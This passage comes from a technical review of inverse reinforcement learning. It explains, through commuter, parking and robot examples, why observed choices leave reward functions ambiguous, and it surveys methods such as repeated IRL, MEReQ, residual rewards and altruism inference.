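where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. If later points count in full, this could give the commuter 5 points for turning into the quiet street and take 5 away when she leaves it. She can't get to work without leaving it, so the total for every trip stays the same, and so do her choices. The record therefore can't show whether she loves turning in and hates driving out, or feels nothing at either corner. Shaping can also move a reward to an earlier step that merely leads to it, which is one way for an observer to mistake value for reward.

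Ambiguity also arises when an action has uncertain results. Suppose the quiet street's two extra minutes are an average, because a level crossing there holds the commuter up for four minutes on half her trips, and she can't tell in advance which. The natural reward function takes away 4 points only when the barrier is down, while an absurd one takes away 4 points only when it is up. Both take away 2 points per trip on average, so they predict the same choices. But if a new timetable keeps the barrier down every morning, then at a sensitivity of 1 the natural function predicts that she will take the quiet street on 35% of trips, and the absurd one predicts 97%.

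Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this second ambiguity redistribution. They prove that wherever a new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can assign those actions practically any value. The result requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as at the level crossing. They also work out which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible when the data is unlimited and the chooser fits the assumed model exactly.

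| What the observer has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of an optimal chooser | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy chooser | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping that treats all starting points alike, and the rewards of steps she can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of paths | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
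| Error-free comparisons of any pieces of paths | The rewards of impossible steps and the scale of the rest, and in some environments nearly everything but their order |

Comparing pieces of paths gets rid of shaping because the observer can ask about the turn into the quiet street without the rest of the trip. The observer also learns more from noisy answers than from error-free ones. A commuter who never made mistakes would take the quiet street every time, which would show only that $q$ is more than 2. Because she takes the main road twice in ten trips, an observer can work out how much more. This relies on her mistakes following the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise wouldn't provide this information.

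Some of the ambiguity is harmless. To plan the best route in the same town, every kind of data in the table is enough except error-free comparisons. Those show that she prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether she would give up B for an even chance of A or C. For a Boltzmann-rational chooser, any reward function that fits her policy also ranks every other policy in that environment correctly, so shaping and redistribution make no practical difference until the environment changes.

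### Choosers whose preferences change as they wait

That reassuring result assumes exponential discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^{t}$. Studies of human behaviour suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. Every kind of discounting except exponential can make a person's preferences change as time passes.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate the problem with the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits, which come one step later, have a reward of $30$. With $k=1$, the plan to join and exercise is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the outset, so it beats going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$,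 so she would rather leave. The same reward function can therefore produce three kinds of behaviour, depending on how she handles this inconsistency. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she would go home, so she never joins.

Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, even if the observer knows that the woman is sophisticated and discounts hyperbolically. Suppose that exercise costs another woman 1 point and brings her no benefit. Once in the gym, both women value exercising at −1, so they behave identically, even if both make Boltzmann-style mistakes. But a patient adviser, who discounts exponentially with $\gamma=0.9$, should tell the first woman to join, because joining and exercising is worth $-1-14.4+24.3=8.9$ points to her, and the second to stay at home, because it is worth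 −1.9 to her.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For each reward function in such an environment, another produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the chooser's discounting and exponential discounting shrink a reward by the same factor over the first step. An assistant could try to avoid the problem by adopting the person's own discounting, but it would then have to decide whether to serve the woman's wish to join or her wish, an hour later, to leave.

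### When the assumed chooser is the wrong one

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the chooser makes decisions. In practice, the observer's behavioural model will be at least slightly wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their 2022 results on this problem in plain language in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. They report that the optimality model is highly sensitive to such errors, the Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate ones, and the causal entropy model lies in between. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how the environment responds to actions. The discount factor is the more worrying of the two because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

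In the commuter example, tolerance to an error can mean that the observer still identifies the better route for her. An observer who assumes a sensitivity of 1 when it is really 0.5 misjudges how much she values quiet, but still correctly concludes that the quiet street is better for her. Getting the sign of the sensitivity wrong would lead the observer to conclude that the quiet street is worse.

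Skalse and Abate's 2022 analysis could only class a learned reward function as equivalent to the true one or not. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity* measures how far apart the two are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. Subtracting one function from the other wouldn't measure this, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers without changing any choices, while two functions with tiny rewards can be almost identical numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Using their measure, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

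This can happen when a choice is rare. If the commuter took the quiet street once in 100 trips, a sensitivity of 1 would imply that quiet is worth −2.60 minutes to her. If she took it once in 1,000 trips, the figure would be −4.91. Her apparent dislike of quiet nearly doubles, although her behaviour differs on fewer than one trip in 100. An observer could make an error of that size by mistaking a few forced diversions for free choices.

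The standard models also assume that the chooser already knows what is good for her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. In the paper's setting, a learner acts and sees the rewards, while a predictor sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function as it goes. The paper considers two kinds of learner.

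The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always acting optimally shrinks to zero over time. The predictor can learn which action she prefers by copying her latest one, and its total loss is then at most 1 more than hers if rewards run from 0 to 1. But it can't learn how much she prefers that action. If she takes the same action at every step, she may value only that action or value all of them equally, and her regret is zero either way. Any estimate is badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and more data doesn't help because her behaviour is the same in both.

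The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann-style choices based on her current estimate of the rewards, which becomes accurate over time. The observer can recover her whole reward function, up to a constant, by converting the frequency of each action into a reward, just as $\ln 4$ came from the ratio of eight trips to two. Suppose the commuter is new in town and takes the quiet street on only two of her first ten trips, then settles into eight in ten. At a sensitivity of 1, the observer's estimate of what quiet is worth to her would rise from 0.61 minutes after ten trips to 3.05 after 100 and 3.35 after 1,000, as her early mistakes become a smaller share of the trips observed.

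The guarantee holds only if the predictor knows the learner's sensitivity, and the bound on the predictor's error gets looser as the learner's rarest action gets rarer. The predictor may also come to match the probabilities of the learner's choices, but this is still a conjecture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational chooser would need exact estimates of her rewards, which people don't have.

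### Why simplicity doesn't separate preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann show that correcting a wrong behavioural model by inferring it from behaviour, along with the reward function, is much harder than it sounds. They describe a chooser by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, the process that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The observer knows her policy $\pi$ completely and looks for pairs with $p(R)=\pi$.

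For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't infer anything about what a person wants from their behaviour. An assistant also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

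- The commuter wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual routes whatever her reward function is.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She hates everything she does, and her planner always picks what she hates most.

A program for any of these pairs needs the policy and a few more lines. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

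The sensible pair, which describes her real tastes and biases, is probably more complex, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify how large this effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds. Any division into planner and reward depends on answers to such questions, which the policy alone doesn't provide.

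They also have a strong argument that doesn't depend on that conjecture. Take the sensible pair and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and her planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The reversals cancel out, so the new pair gives the same policy. It is only trivially longer, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. In the commuter's case, suppose she takes the quiet street on 35% of trips when the detour grows to four minutes, just as a sensitivity of 1 predicts. Her record also fits a commuter who enjoys every minute in traffic, dislikes quiet as much as she enjoys 3.39 of those minutes, and tends to choose what she likes less. Both commuters would take the quiet street equally often for every length of detour. An assistant that acted on the second account would send her down the longest and noisiest road.

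These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. But designing that language would require already knowing the right answer.

### What an observer can add

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and their judgements often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Some are much easier to defend than others. Few people would argue that the commuter systematically chooses the worse route, and assuming that she doesn't is enough to rule out the perverse reading. But the claim that her sensitivity is 1 and not 0.5 requires evidence.

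Researchers can get some of that evidence from psychology, by building biases such as hyperbolic discounting and risk aversion into their models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. This suggests that improving a model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step before inferring the reward, but had serious practical difficulties. Evidence may be easier to get for a trained machine than for a person, because the machine's designers know how they trained it and can inspect its workings.

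Richer data can also reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data with different ambiguities rules out more reward functions than either does alone. Within a single environment, though, most kinds of data have similar ambiguities, so they suggest observing the same chooser in several environments, an idea that Amin and colleagues developed by varying the task. For the commuter, a longer detour distinguished a sensitivity of 1 from 0.5. But observing her on more roads won't distinguish her from her reversed twin, because the two behave alike on every road. Asking her helps only if the observer assumes that she knows her preferences and reports them sincerely, and even the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

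An observer may also decide that predicting choices is enough. All of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs predict the policy perfectly, so someone who needs only the predictions has no reason to choose between them. A traffic engineer who wants to know how many cars use the quiet street can work with eight trips in ten and ignore why people take it, at least until the road changes. A navigation app meant to help the commuter needs to know the reason even if the road stays the same. It should send her down the quiet street if she likes quiet, but tell her that the main road is two minutes faster if she has misjudged the traffic.

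## Separating lasting preferences from the reward of a single task

Suppose the navigation app has data only on the commuter's drives to work. It can't infer whether she prefers quiet streets only on that trip, perhaps because she rehearses her meetings on the way, or wherever she drives. Data from trips to the supermarket or the airport would help, because her destination and urgency change while her tastes may stay the same. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) extended IRL to several tasks at once and suggested using it to analyse what motivates people in behavioural experiments. Amin and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the observer already knows the reward for each task and has to infer only what the person's own preferences add to it.

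### What one task leaves open

Amin and colleagues study a setting they call repeated IRL, in which a person acts optimally in every task for the reward $\theta_\star+R$. The agent knows the environment and the task reward $R$, both of which can change between tasks, but it doesn't know $\theta_\star$, the preference that stays the same across tasks. In their parallel-parking example, $R$ rewards only the manoeuvre, while $\theta_\star$ contains the principles of good driving, such as courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles. The person can't simply tell the car what $\theta_\star$ is, but she can judge how it parks and demonstrate a better way.

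A single task can't identify $\theta_\star$, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in it. The passenger's choice of the far bay showed only that her penalty for boxing in a neighbour is at least 15 points, and repeating that choice a thousand times would show no more. But suppose that in another car park the far bay takes 40 seconds to reach and is worth 60 points. If she takes the near bay there, the penalty can be at most 30, so the two tasks together place it between 15 and 30 points.

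Amin and colleagues prove that two candidates for $\theta_\star$ lead to the same best policies in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Tasks that vary enough can therefore determine $\theta_\star$ up to that constant. If two candidates differ in any other way, we can set the task reward to minus one of them. Every state is then worth zero under that candidate, so the person doesn't care where she goes, but under the other candidate some states are still better than others, so in a suitable environment she does care. The constant affects no choice, and we can remove it by fixing the value of one reference state at zero.

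This result depends on attaching rewards to states. The commuter's record fitted a reward of 5 points for turning into the quiet street and −5 for leaving it. If those points are attached to two places on the road, a task that ends halfway down the street will reveal them. But potential-based shaping can make them undetectable from behaviour in every environment if rewards can depend on any step from one state to the next.

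### Finding a preference by changing its price

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta_\star$ by binary search. Amin and colleagues use an artificial environment in which the person starts in some state and can either stay there permanently or move permanently to the reference state, which is worth zero. She stays if $\theta_\star+R$ is positive in her starting state and leaves if it is negative, so the learner can vary $R$ until it finds the value at which her choice switches.

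Suppose the starting state is a parking position that boxes a neighbour in, and the passenger values it at −0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner observes only whether she stays. Each time, it offers a task reward at the midpoint of the range that her earlier choices have not ruled out.

| Task reward for staying | Total worth to her | What she does | Where $\theta_\star$ must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
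| 0 | −0.62 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | Leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | Stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.005 | Stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |
| 0.5625 | −0.0575 | Leaves | −0.625 to −0.5625 |

Each task halves the range, so seven are enough to find the value to within 0.01. In general, an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ tasks, however many states there are, because the learner can search all of them at the same time. In practice, the method would take more work than the number of tasks suggests, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting state. With 1,000 states, she has to make about 1,000 choices per task.

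Engineers usually can't rebuild the environment so freely. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that can change the task reward but has to keep the environment. This works only if the available policies differ enough. If every quiet street in town also passes a school, for example, changing the task reward won't reveal whether the commuter likes quiet or likes passing schools. Their guarantee weakens as the policies become more alike, and disappears if some combination of features is the same under all of them.

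### When the learner has to take tasks as they come

In a second version of the problem, the agent can't choose its tasks, just as a household robot can't choose its owner's errands. Tasks arrive in any order, and an adversary may even pick them. If the agent's proposal for a task falls short by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates her own policy. Amin and colleagues want to limit the total number of surprises.

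Their algorithm keeps a region that contains every value of $\theta_\star$ that is still possible. The region is an ellipse if $\theta_\star$ consists of two unknown numbers, and an ellipsoid if it consists of more.

1. The agent takes the centre of the region, $c$, as its best guess and acts optimally for $c+R$.
2. If the person is satisfied, the region stays as it is.
3. If she is surprised, she demonstrates what she would have done. This rules out every candidate on one side of a cut through the centre.
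4. The agent encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that fits and moves its guess to the new centre.

The cut comes from comparing two inequalities. Let $x$ describe how much time the agent's policy spends in each state, and $x^\star$ how much the person's does. The surprise means that her policy is better for her by more than $\epsilon$, while the agent chose its policy because it looked at least as good under $c$:

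$$(\theta_\star+R)^{\top}(x^\star-x)>\epsilon,\qquad (c+R)^{\top}(x^\star-x)\le 0$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $R$ and leaves

$$(\theta_\star-c)^{\top}(x^\star-x)>\epsilon$$

So $\theta_\star$ must lie on a known side of $c$. Every surprise shrinks the volume of the region by at least a fixed proportion, but no cut ever removes candidates very close to $\theta_\star$. The volume therefore can't shrink for ever, and the number of surprises is at most

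$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}=O\!\left(d^2\log\frac d\epsilon\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown values in $\theta_\star$. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from pedestrians, $d$ is the number of features, however many states there are. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 101 surprises for three features, 1,064 for ten, and about 121,000 for 100. Ordinary errands would presumably cause fewer than this worst case. But Amin and colleagues also prove that an opponent can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so some growth with $d$ is unavoidable.

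An agent that rarely surprises its owner has not necessarily found $\theta_\star$. If a robot gets the same errand every day, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about its owner. It will know $\theta_\star$ to within $\epsilon$ only when its behaviour would not surprise her on any possible task, and it cannot ensure this while someone else chooses the tasks.

People also rarely demonstrate a whole policy. In a more realistic version, the person watches a single run, objects to any clearly bad action, and shows what she would do from that point. If she started again from the beginning, she might never reach the situation where the agent went wrong. Because a single run depends partly on chance, the agent waits for a batch of corrections before each cut, and the limit on mistakes grows roughly as $d^2/\epsilon^2$. These results are all theorems, so they don't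 show how well actual drivers or robot owners fit the assumptions.

### Learning only the difference

Engineers often have a trained policy without a record of the reward behind it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, start from such a policy and a person who takes over whenever she dislikes what it does. Their method, MEReQ, infers only a residual reward, meaning what must be added to the old reward to explain her interventions:

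$$r_{\text{human}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+w^{\top}f(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the unknown reward behind the old policy, $f$ lists the features on which the person and the policy disagree, and $w$ holds their weights. Like maximum-entropy IRL, the method finds the weights by matching feature counts, but it compares only the features in $f$, and only while the person is in control. It runs the current policy in a simulator to predict the counts.

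It then has to improve the policy without knowing $r$. This is possible because the old policy already carries the necessary information. Chen and colleagues assume that it chooses actions with probability $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q^\star$ is the long-run value of an action under the old reward and $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. The logarithm of $\pi$ therefore shows how much better one action is than another. A technique called residual Q-learning computes only the change in long-run value, $Q_{\text{res}}$, by repeating the update

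$$Q_{\text{res}}(s,a)\leftarrow w^{\top}f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\hat\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\frac{Q_{\text{res}}(s',a')+\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')}{\hat\alpha}\right]$$

The new policy, whose randomness is $\hat\alpha$, is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\frac{Q_{\text{res}}(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\alpha}$$

For example, suppose the old policy picks the right-hand lane 20% of the time and the left-hand lane 80%, and the residual makes the right-hand lane worth 2 points more in the long run. With both $\alpha$ and $\hat\alpha$ equal to 1, the new odds of right to left are $0.2\,e^2$ to 0.8, so the car picks the right-hand lane 65% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing why the old policy preferred the left.

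Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane highway and on a robot arm that pushes a wine bottle to a target. The old driving policy had learned to go fast and avoid collisions, and the supervisor wanted it to keep right. The old arm policy pushed the bottle at any height, and the supervisor wanted it to push near the bottom, where the bottle is less likely to tip. The table shows how many time steps of supervisor control each method needed before the supervisor intervened less than 5% of the time. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

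| Test | MEReQ | Ordinary IRL, starting from the old policy | Ordinary IRL, starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, programmed supervisor | 2,252 ± 408 | 4,330 ± 1,255 | 4,363 ± 1,266 |
| Simulated arm, programmed supervisor | 2,342 ± 424 | 2,976 ± 933 | 5,298 ± 2,000 |
| Simulated highway, human supervisor | 654 ± 174 | 1,270 ± 440 | 2,482 ± 390 |
| Real arm, human supervisor | 423 ± 107 | 564 ± 35 | 879 ± 56 |

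MEReQ needed the least supervision on average in all four comparisons. Its lead over ordinary IRL that starts from the old policy is clear on the highway but less certain for the arm, where the intervals overlap in simulation and just touch on the real robot. The human tests had only three trials per method.

The tests also made the preference easy to find. The researchers told the human supervisors what to prefer, and the highway display showed the residual reward of the current state. They also gave the algorithm the list of features on which supervisor and policy might differ. So the results show that MEReQ can quickly pass a preference on to a policy when somebody has already identified it, which is easier than finding one that nobody has put into words.

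Policies can also behave quite differently even when the supervisor rarely intervenes. In the simulated bottle task, Chen and colleagues compared policies that had each brought interventions down to 10% or less. The programmed supervisor's own policy averaged −115.9 points, MEReQ's −140.5, and ordinary IRL's −214.1 even when it started from the old policy.

MEReQ can treat the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as approved behaviour, which helped to stabilise training. This assumes that people who don't intervene are content. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses interventions more directly, giving the agent −1 whenever the person steps in and 0 otherwise, and adding this to the old policy's implicit reward by residual Q-learning. Nobody has to list features, but the agent learns where people step in without learning why, which probably makes what it learns harder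 to apply in a new task.

A similar idea works when designers do have a reward but don't fully trust it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a prior reward $r^0$, which may be hand-written, generated by a language model or learned from demonstrations. They then train a correction $r'$ on choices between pairs of short clips, using the logistic formula for comparing two paths:

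$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\left(s,a,r^0(s,a)\right)$$

The hardest test on a real robot was to pick up a block and carry it to a target. The prior reward only encouraged the hand to approach the block. After 600,000 training steps in simulation, the robot succeeded in 85% of real attempts, while a robot whose whole reward came from comparisons never succeeded. After 800,000 steps, the figures were 95% and 0%. The gap was small on easier tasks, such as pushing a block (95% against 90%). The comparisons in these robot tests came from a program that knew the true task reward. In a simulated window-opening task, five volunteers labelled 400 pairs of clips, and the method again learned faster. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward as a guide.

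The residual in either method is whatever the starting policy or reward lacks for the task at hand, so it may contain the person's lasting preferences, a repair to a badly written task reward, or both. In a simulated test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of their hand-written reward, and the robot still reached 100% success because the learned correction undid the reversal. Such a correction mostly reflects the mistake in the prior reward, so it would be a poor guide to what the person wants in other tasks.

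Learning one residual from several tasks comes closer to what Amin and colleagues had in mind. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) gives each task its own known reward and adds one learned reward that all the tasks share. A separate policy learns each task, while a program with shared weights learns to distinguish the policies' behaviour from an expert's. The shared reward therefore has to capture how the expert differs from the policies in every task. A reward learned from only one task could reflect something that happened to accompany good behaviour in that task. The paper finds that training on a variety of tasks is important for the learned reward to work in new ones.

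### Separating a person's own wants from concern for others

Even a preference that holds in every task can have several sources. The passenger may avoid boxing people in because she dislikes tight parking, or because the neighbour would suffer. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate such motives by changing the company a person is in. They model the total reward that agent $i$ pursues in a group as

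$$R_i=r_i+\lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, which they call "intrinsic" because it doesn't depend on anyone else's welfare. It could still reward something useful only as a means to something else. The term $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of its companions' own rewards, and the weight on that average, $\lambda_i$, is the agent's altruism. At 0 the agent ignores others, at 1 it counts their average welfare as much as its own, and at −1 it wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

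Suppose one neighbour would lose 40 points if he were boxed in, and the passenger has an altruism of 0.5. She subtracts 20 points from the near bay for boxing him in, which leaves it with 70, so she takes the far bay, which scores 75. A selfish passenger who dislikes tight parking by 20 points makes the same choice. Now suppose the neighbour is someone else, who is staying all day and would lose only 4 points. The altruistic passenger subtracts only 2 points and takes the near bay, while the selfish one still takes the far bay.

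Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If a group can hold k agents, then k + 1 agents are enough as long as each appears in two groups, and three groups can achieve this. An observer can then recover each agent's altruism exactly, and that agent's own reward up to a constant, if the agent's companions behave differently enough in the two groups. The proof assumes that each agent makes Boltzmann-style choices in response to what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis say the condition on companions is hard to check in practice.

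Their preferred algorithm doesn't require exactly Boltzmann-style behaviour. It estimates the agents' policies from the record, then gives more weight to reward functions under which those policies are close to each agent's best noisy response. They tested it on randomly generated games with 512 states and four agents, who played in groups of three. On a scale where 1 is the error expected from guessing, its error for altruism was 0.024 with data from all four possible groups, and 0.352 with the same amount of data from a single group. A different method that does assume Boltzmann-style choices had an error of 0.059 with only one group, so data from a single group could still be useful in these games. That method did worse in games with four players.

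A cooking simulation shows why the separation matters. Two of three simulated chefs worked each shift, and each got points for cooking, delivering or both. All the chefs were somewhat hostile, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' own rewards from 1,000 runs, then replaced a chef with an AI partner set to any chosen level of altruism. With their method, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. A rival method, which used data from one pair of chefs, inferred the wrong rewards. Making that method's AI partner more altruistic didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was working towards goals the chef didn't have.

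These experiments used simulated agents that behaved as the theory assumes. The model also requires every agent to know what the others want and to be equally altruistic towards all of them, so it can't describe a driver who gives way to her neighbours but not to strangers.

### What the observer has to get right

Repeated IRL resolves ambiguities of ordinary IRL that behaviour alone can't, partly by assuming that the observer knows $R$. Knowing $R$ also rules out the commuter's reversed twin from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the twin had to enjoy every minute in traffic, whereas the task reward penalises each minute. In the binary search, the observer could likewise recognise a person who tended to choose the worse option, because that person would become less willing to stay as the reward for staying rose.

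Some errors in $R$ are harmless. If staying in the boxed-in position always brings the passenger 0.1 points that the task reward leaves out, the learner will estimate −0.52 instead of −0.62 and still predict her choices correctly. Errors that vary between tasks are more harmful. If the offer of 0.75 were worth only 0.6 to her, she would leave, and the learner would infer that $\theta_\star$ is below −0.75. Its later offers would only move its estimate closer to −0.75, without correcting the mistake.

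According to *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), Woodworth and colleagues relaxed the assumption by learning how much weight a person gives the task reward, but still assumed perfect knowledge of the task reward itself. The paper's own method learns the task reward from different people's demonstrations of the same task, treating what they share as the task and the rest as individual strategy. But if every driver avoids boxing people in while parking, the method would presumably include that courtesy in the task reward.

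The assumption that $\theta_\star$ is constant is hard to test separately. Suppose the passenger is rushing to hospital and boxes her neighbour in. Her concern for neighbours may have lapsed, or each second may now subtract 10 points instead of 1. In the second case, the near bay is worth −20 points, including the usual penalty of 20, and the far bay is worth −150, so her choice is consistent with the same $\theta_\star$. An observer can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how urgent the trip is.

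Designers who can't assume that preferences stay constant across tasks sometimes specify the exceptions by hand. *Assistive Gym* (2019), a simulator for robots that help people with physical care, adds a common set of human preferences to each task's reward, such as a dislike of strong forces on the body. Designers can turn each preference on or off for a given task. A constant $\theta_\star$ can represent the same pattern if its features include the circumstances, for instance "strong force during feeding" instead of "strong force". But each added distinction increases $d$, and the limit on surprises grows roughly with $d^2$.

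Assuming near-optimal behaviour is more forgiving, at least when people's mistakes are small. Suppose the passenger makes a mistake in the binary search and leaves when the offer is 0.625. Staying was better by only 0.005, and the learner ends up at −0.625, which is almost right. A mistake at 0.75 would leave the learner wrong by 0.13, but she is less likely to make one there because her two options differ more in value. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) found that a method that weighs many candidate reward functions can infer preferences accurately even from someone who acts on them poorly.

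Learning is less robust to more serious mistakes. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated tasks, pressing a button, a robot with a hand-written prior reward succeeded 98.8% of the time when 10% of the comparisons were wrong, but only 46.0% of the time when 15% were wrong. Without the prior, the same method succeeded 16.0% of the time at the lower error rate and 2.3% at the higher one.

A missing feature can mislead the observer even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a supervisor moves the car to the right-hand lane because her exit is coming up. A model with features for speed, collisions and lane position, like the one Chen and colleagues used, has no feature for the exit, so it infers a preference for the right-hand lane. On a road where her exit is on the left, a car using that model would steer her away from the exit.

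A preference that holds across tasks need not be an end in itself, because the same means can be useful in every task. A preference for financial well-being, for instance, would look constant simply because money is useful on almost any errand. More tasks help separate ends from means only if some of them break the link between the two and the model can represent both. If the passenger avoids boxing people in only because angry neighbours scratch her doors, the learner would need a record of scratches and some car parks where nobody would scratch a car. If it records only how she parks, it will find a stable penalty for boxing people in and could easily mistake her worry about the paintwork for courtesy.

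## Telling ends from means

Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice is as hard to interpret as the behaviour of the passenger who may only be worried about her paintwork. Suppose Alice gets 3 points of pleasure from ice cream and −2 from vegetables, but expects the vegetables to bring her 8 points of better health. She then values the vegetables at 6 points in total, so she chooses them. Her sister doesn't care about health, but enjoys vegetables at 6 points and ice cream at 3. Both women prefer vegetables by 3 points, so they choose alike, and if they are Boltzmann-rational they even make mistakes equally often. But Alice would value an equally healthy ice cream at 11 points and her sister would still value it at 3, so offering it would help Alice but not her sister.

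The taste of the vegetables is reward, while the health Alice expects from them is part of the value of having eaten them. An assistant that records all 6 points as reward mistakes a means to health for an end.

### Choices that depend on what comes next

Methods that learn a reward function from choices between pairs of clips usually assume that people compare the total reward within each clip, called its partial return. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that people also consider where each clip ends. In one example, a robot on a grid loses a point for every step on its way to a treasure. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. The single step has the higher partial return, −1 against −2, but most people would presumably prefer the two steps. Someone who believed the robot could leave the grid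 on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, might still prefer the single step.

Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip $h=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T)$ by its bootstrapped return:

$$B(h)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is the reward the person expects after the clip's final state, whether or not she is right. The probability that she picks one clip over another is the usual logistic function of the difference between their scores. If an observer instead assumes that she judges clips by partial return, the reward she expects after a clip will look like reward within it. A chess fan who picks clips in which White captures the queen may seem to value the capture itself, although she only wants White to win.

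The remedy is to fit $r$ and $V$ together. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, so every corner seemed close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, which is a lot for a world with 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because $V$ then cancels out and only the rewards affect the choice.

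These simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes. Marklund and Van Roy also prove that a fitted $r$ correctly ranks long-run futures if the person imagines the future in one consistent way and the data cover all possible clips. The clips need to start in different states, because if every pair started in the same one, an observer could move points between $r$ and $V$ without changing any predicted choice, much as potential-based shaping moves points between steps. The method also relies on showing people outcomes. An observer who sees only a person's actions can't learn whether she was pleased with the result, which makes her goals harder to separate from her beliefs.

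### How a small mistake can ruin the result

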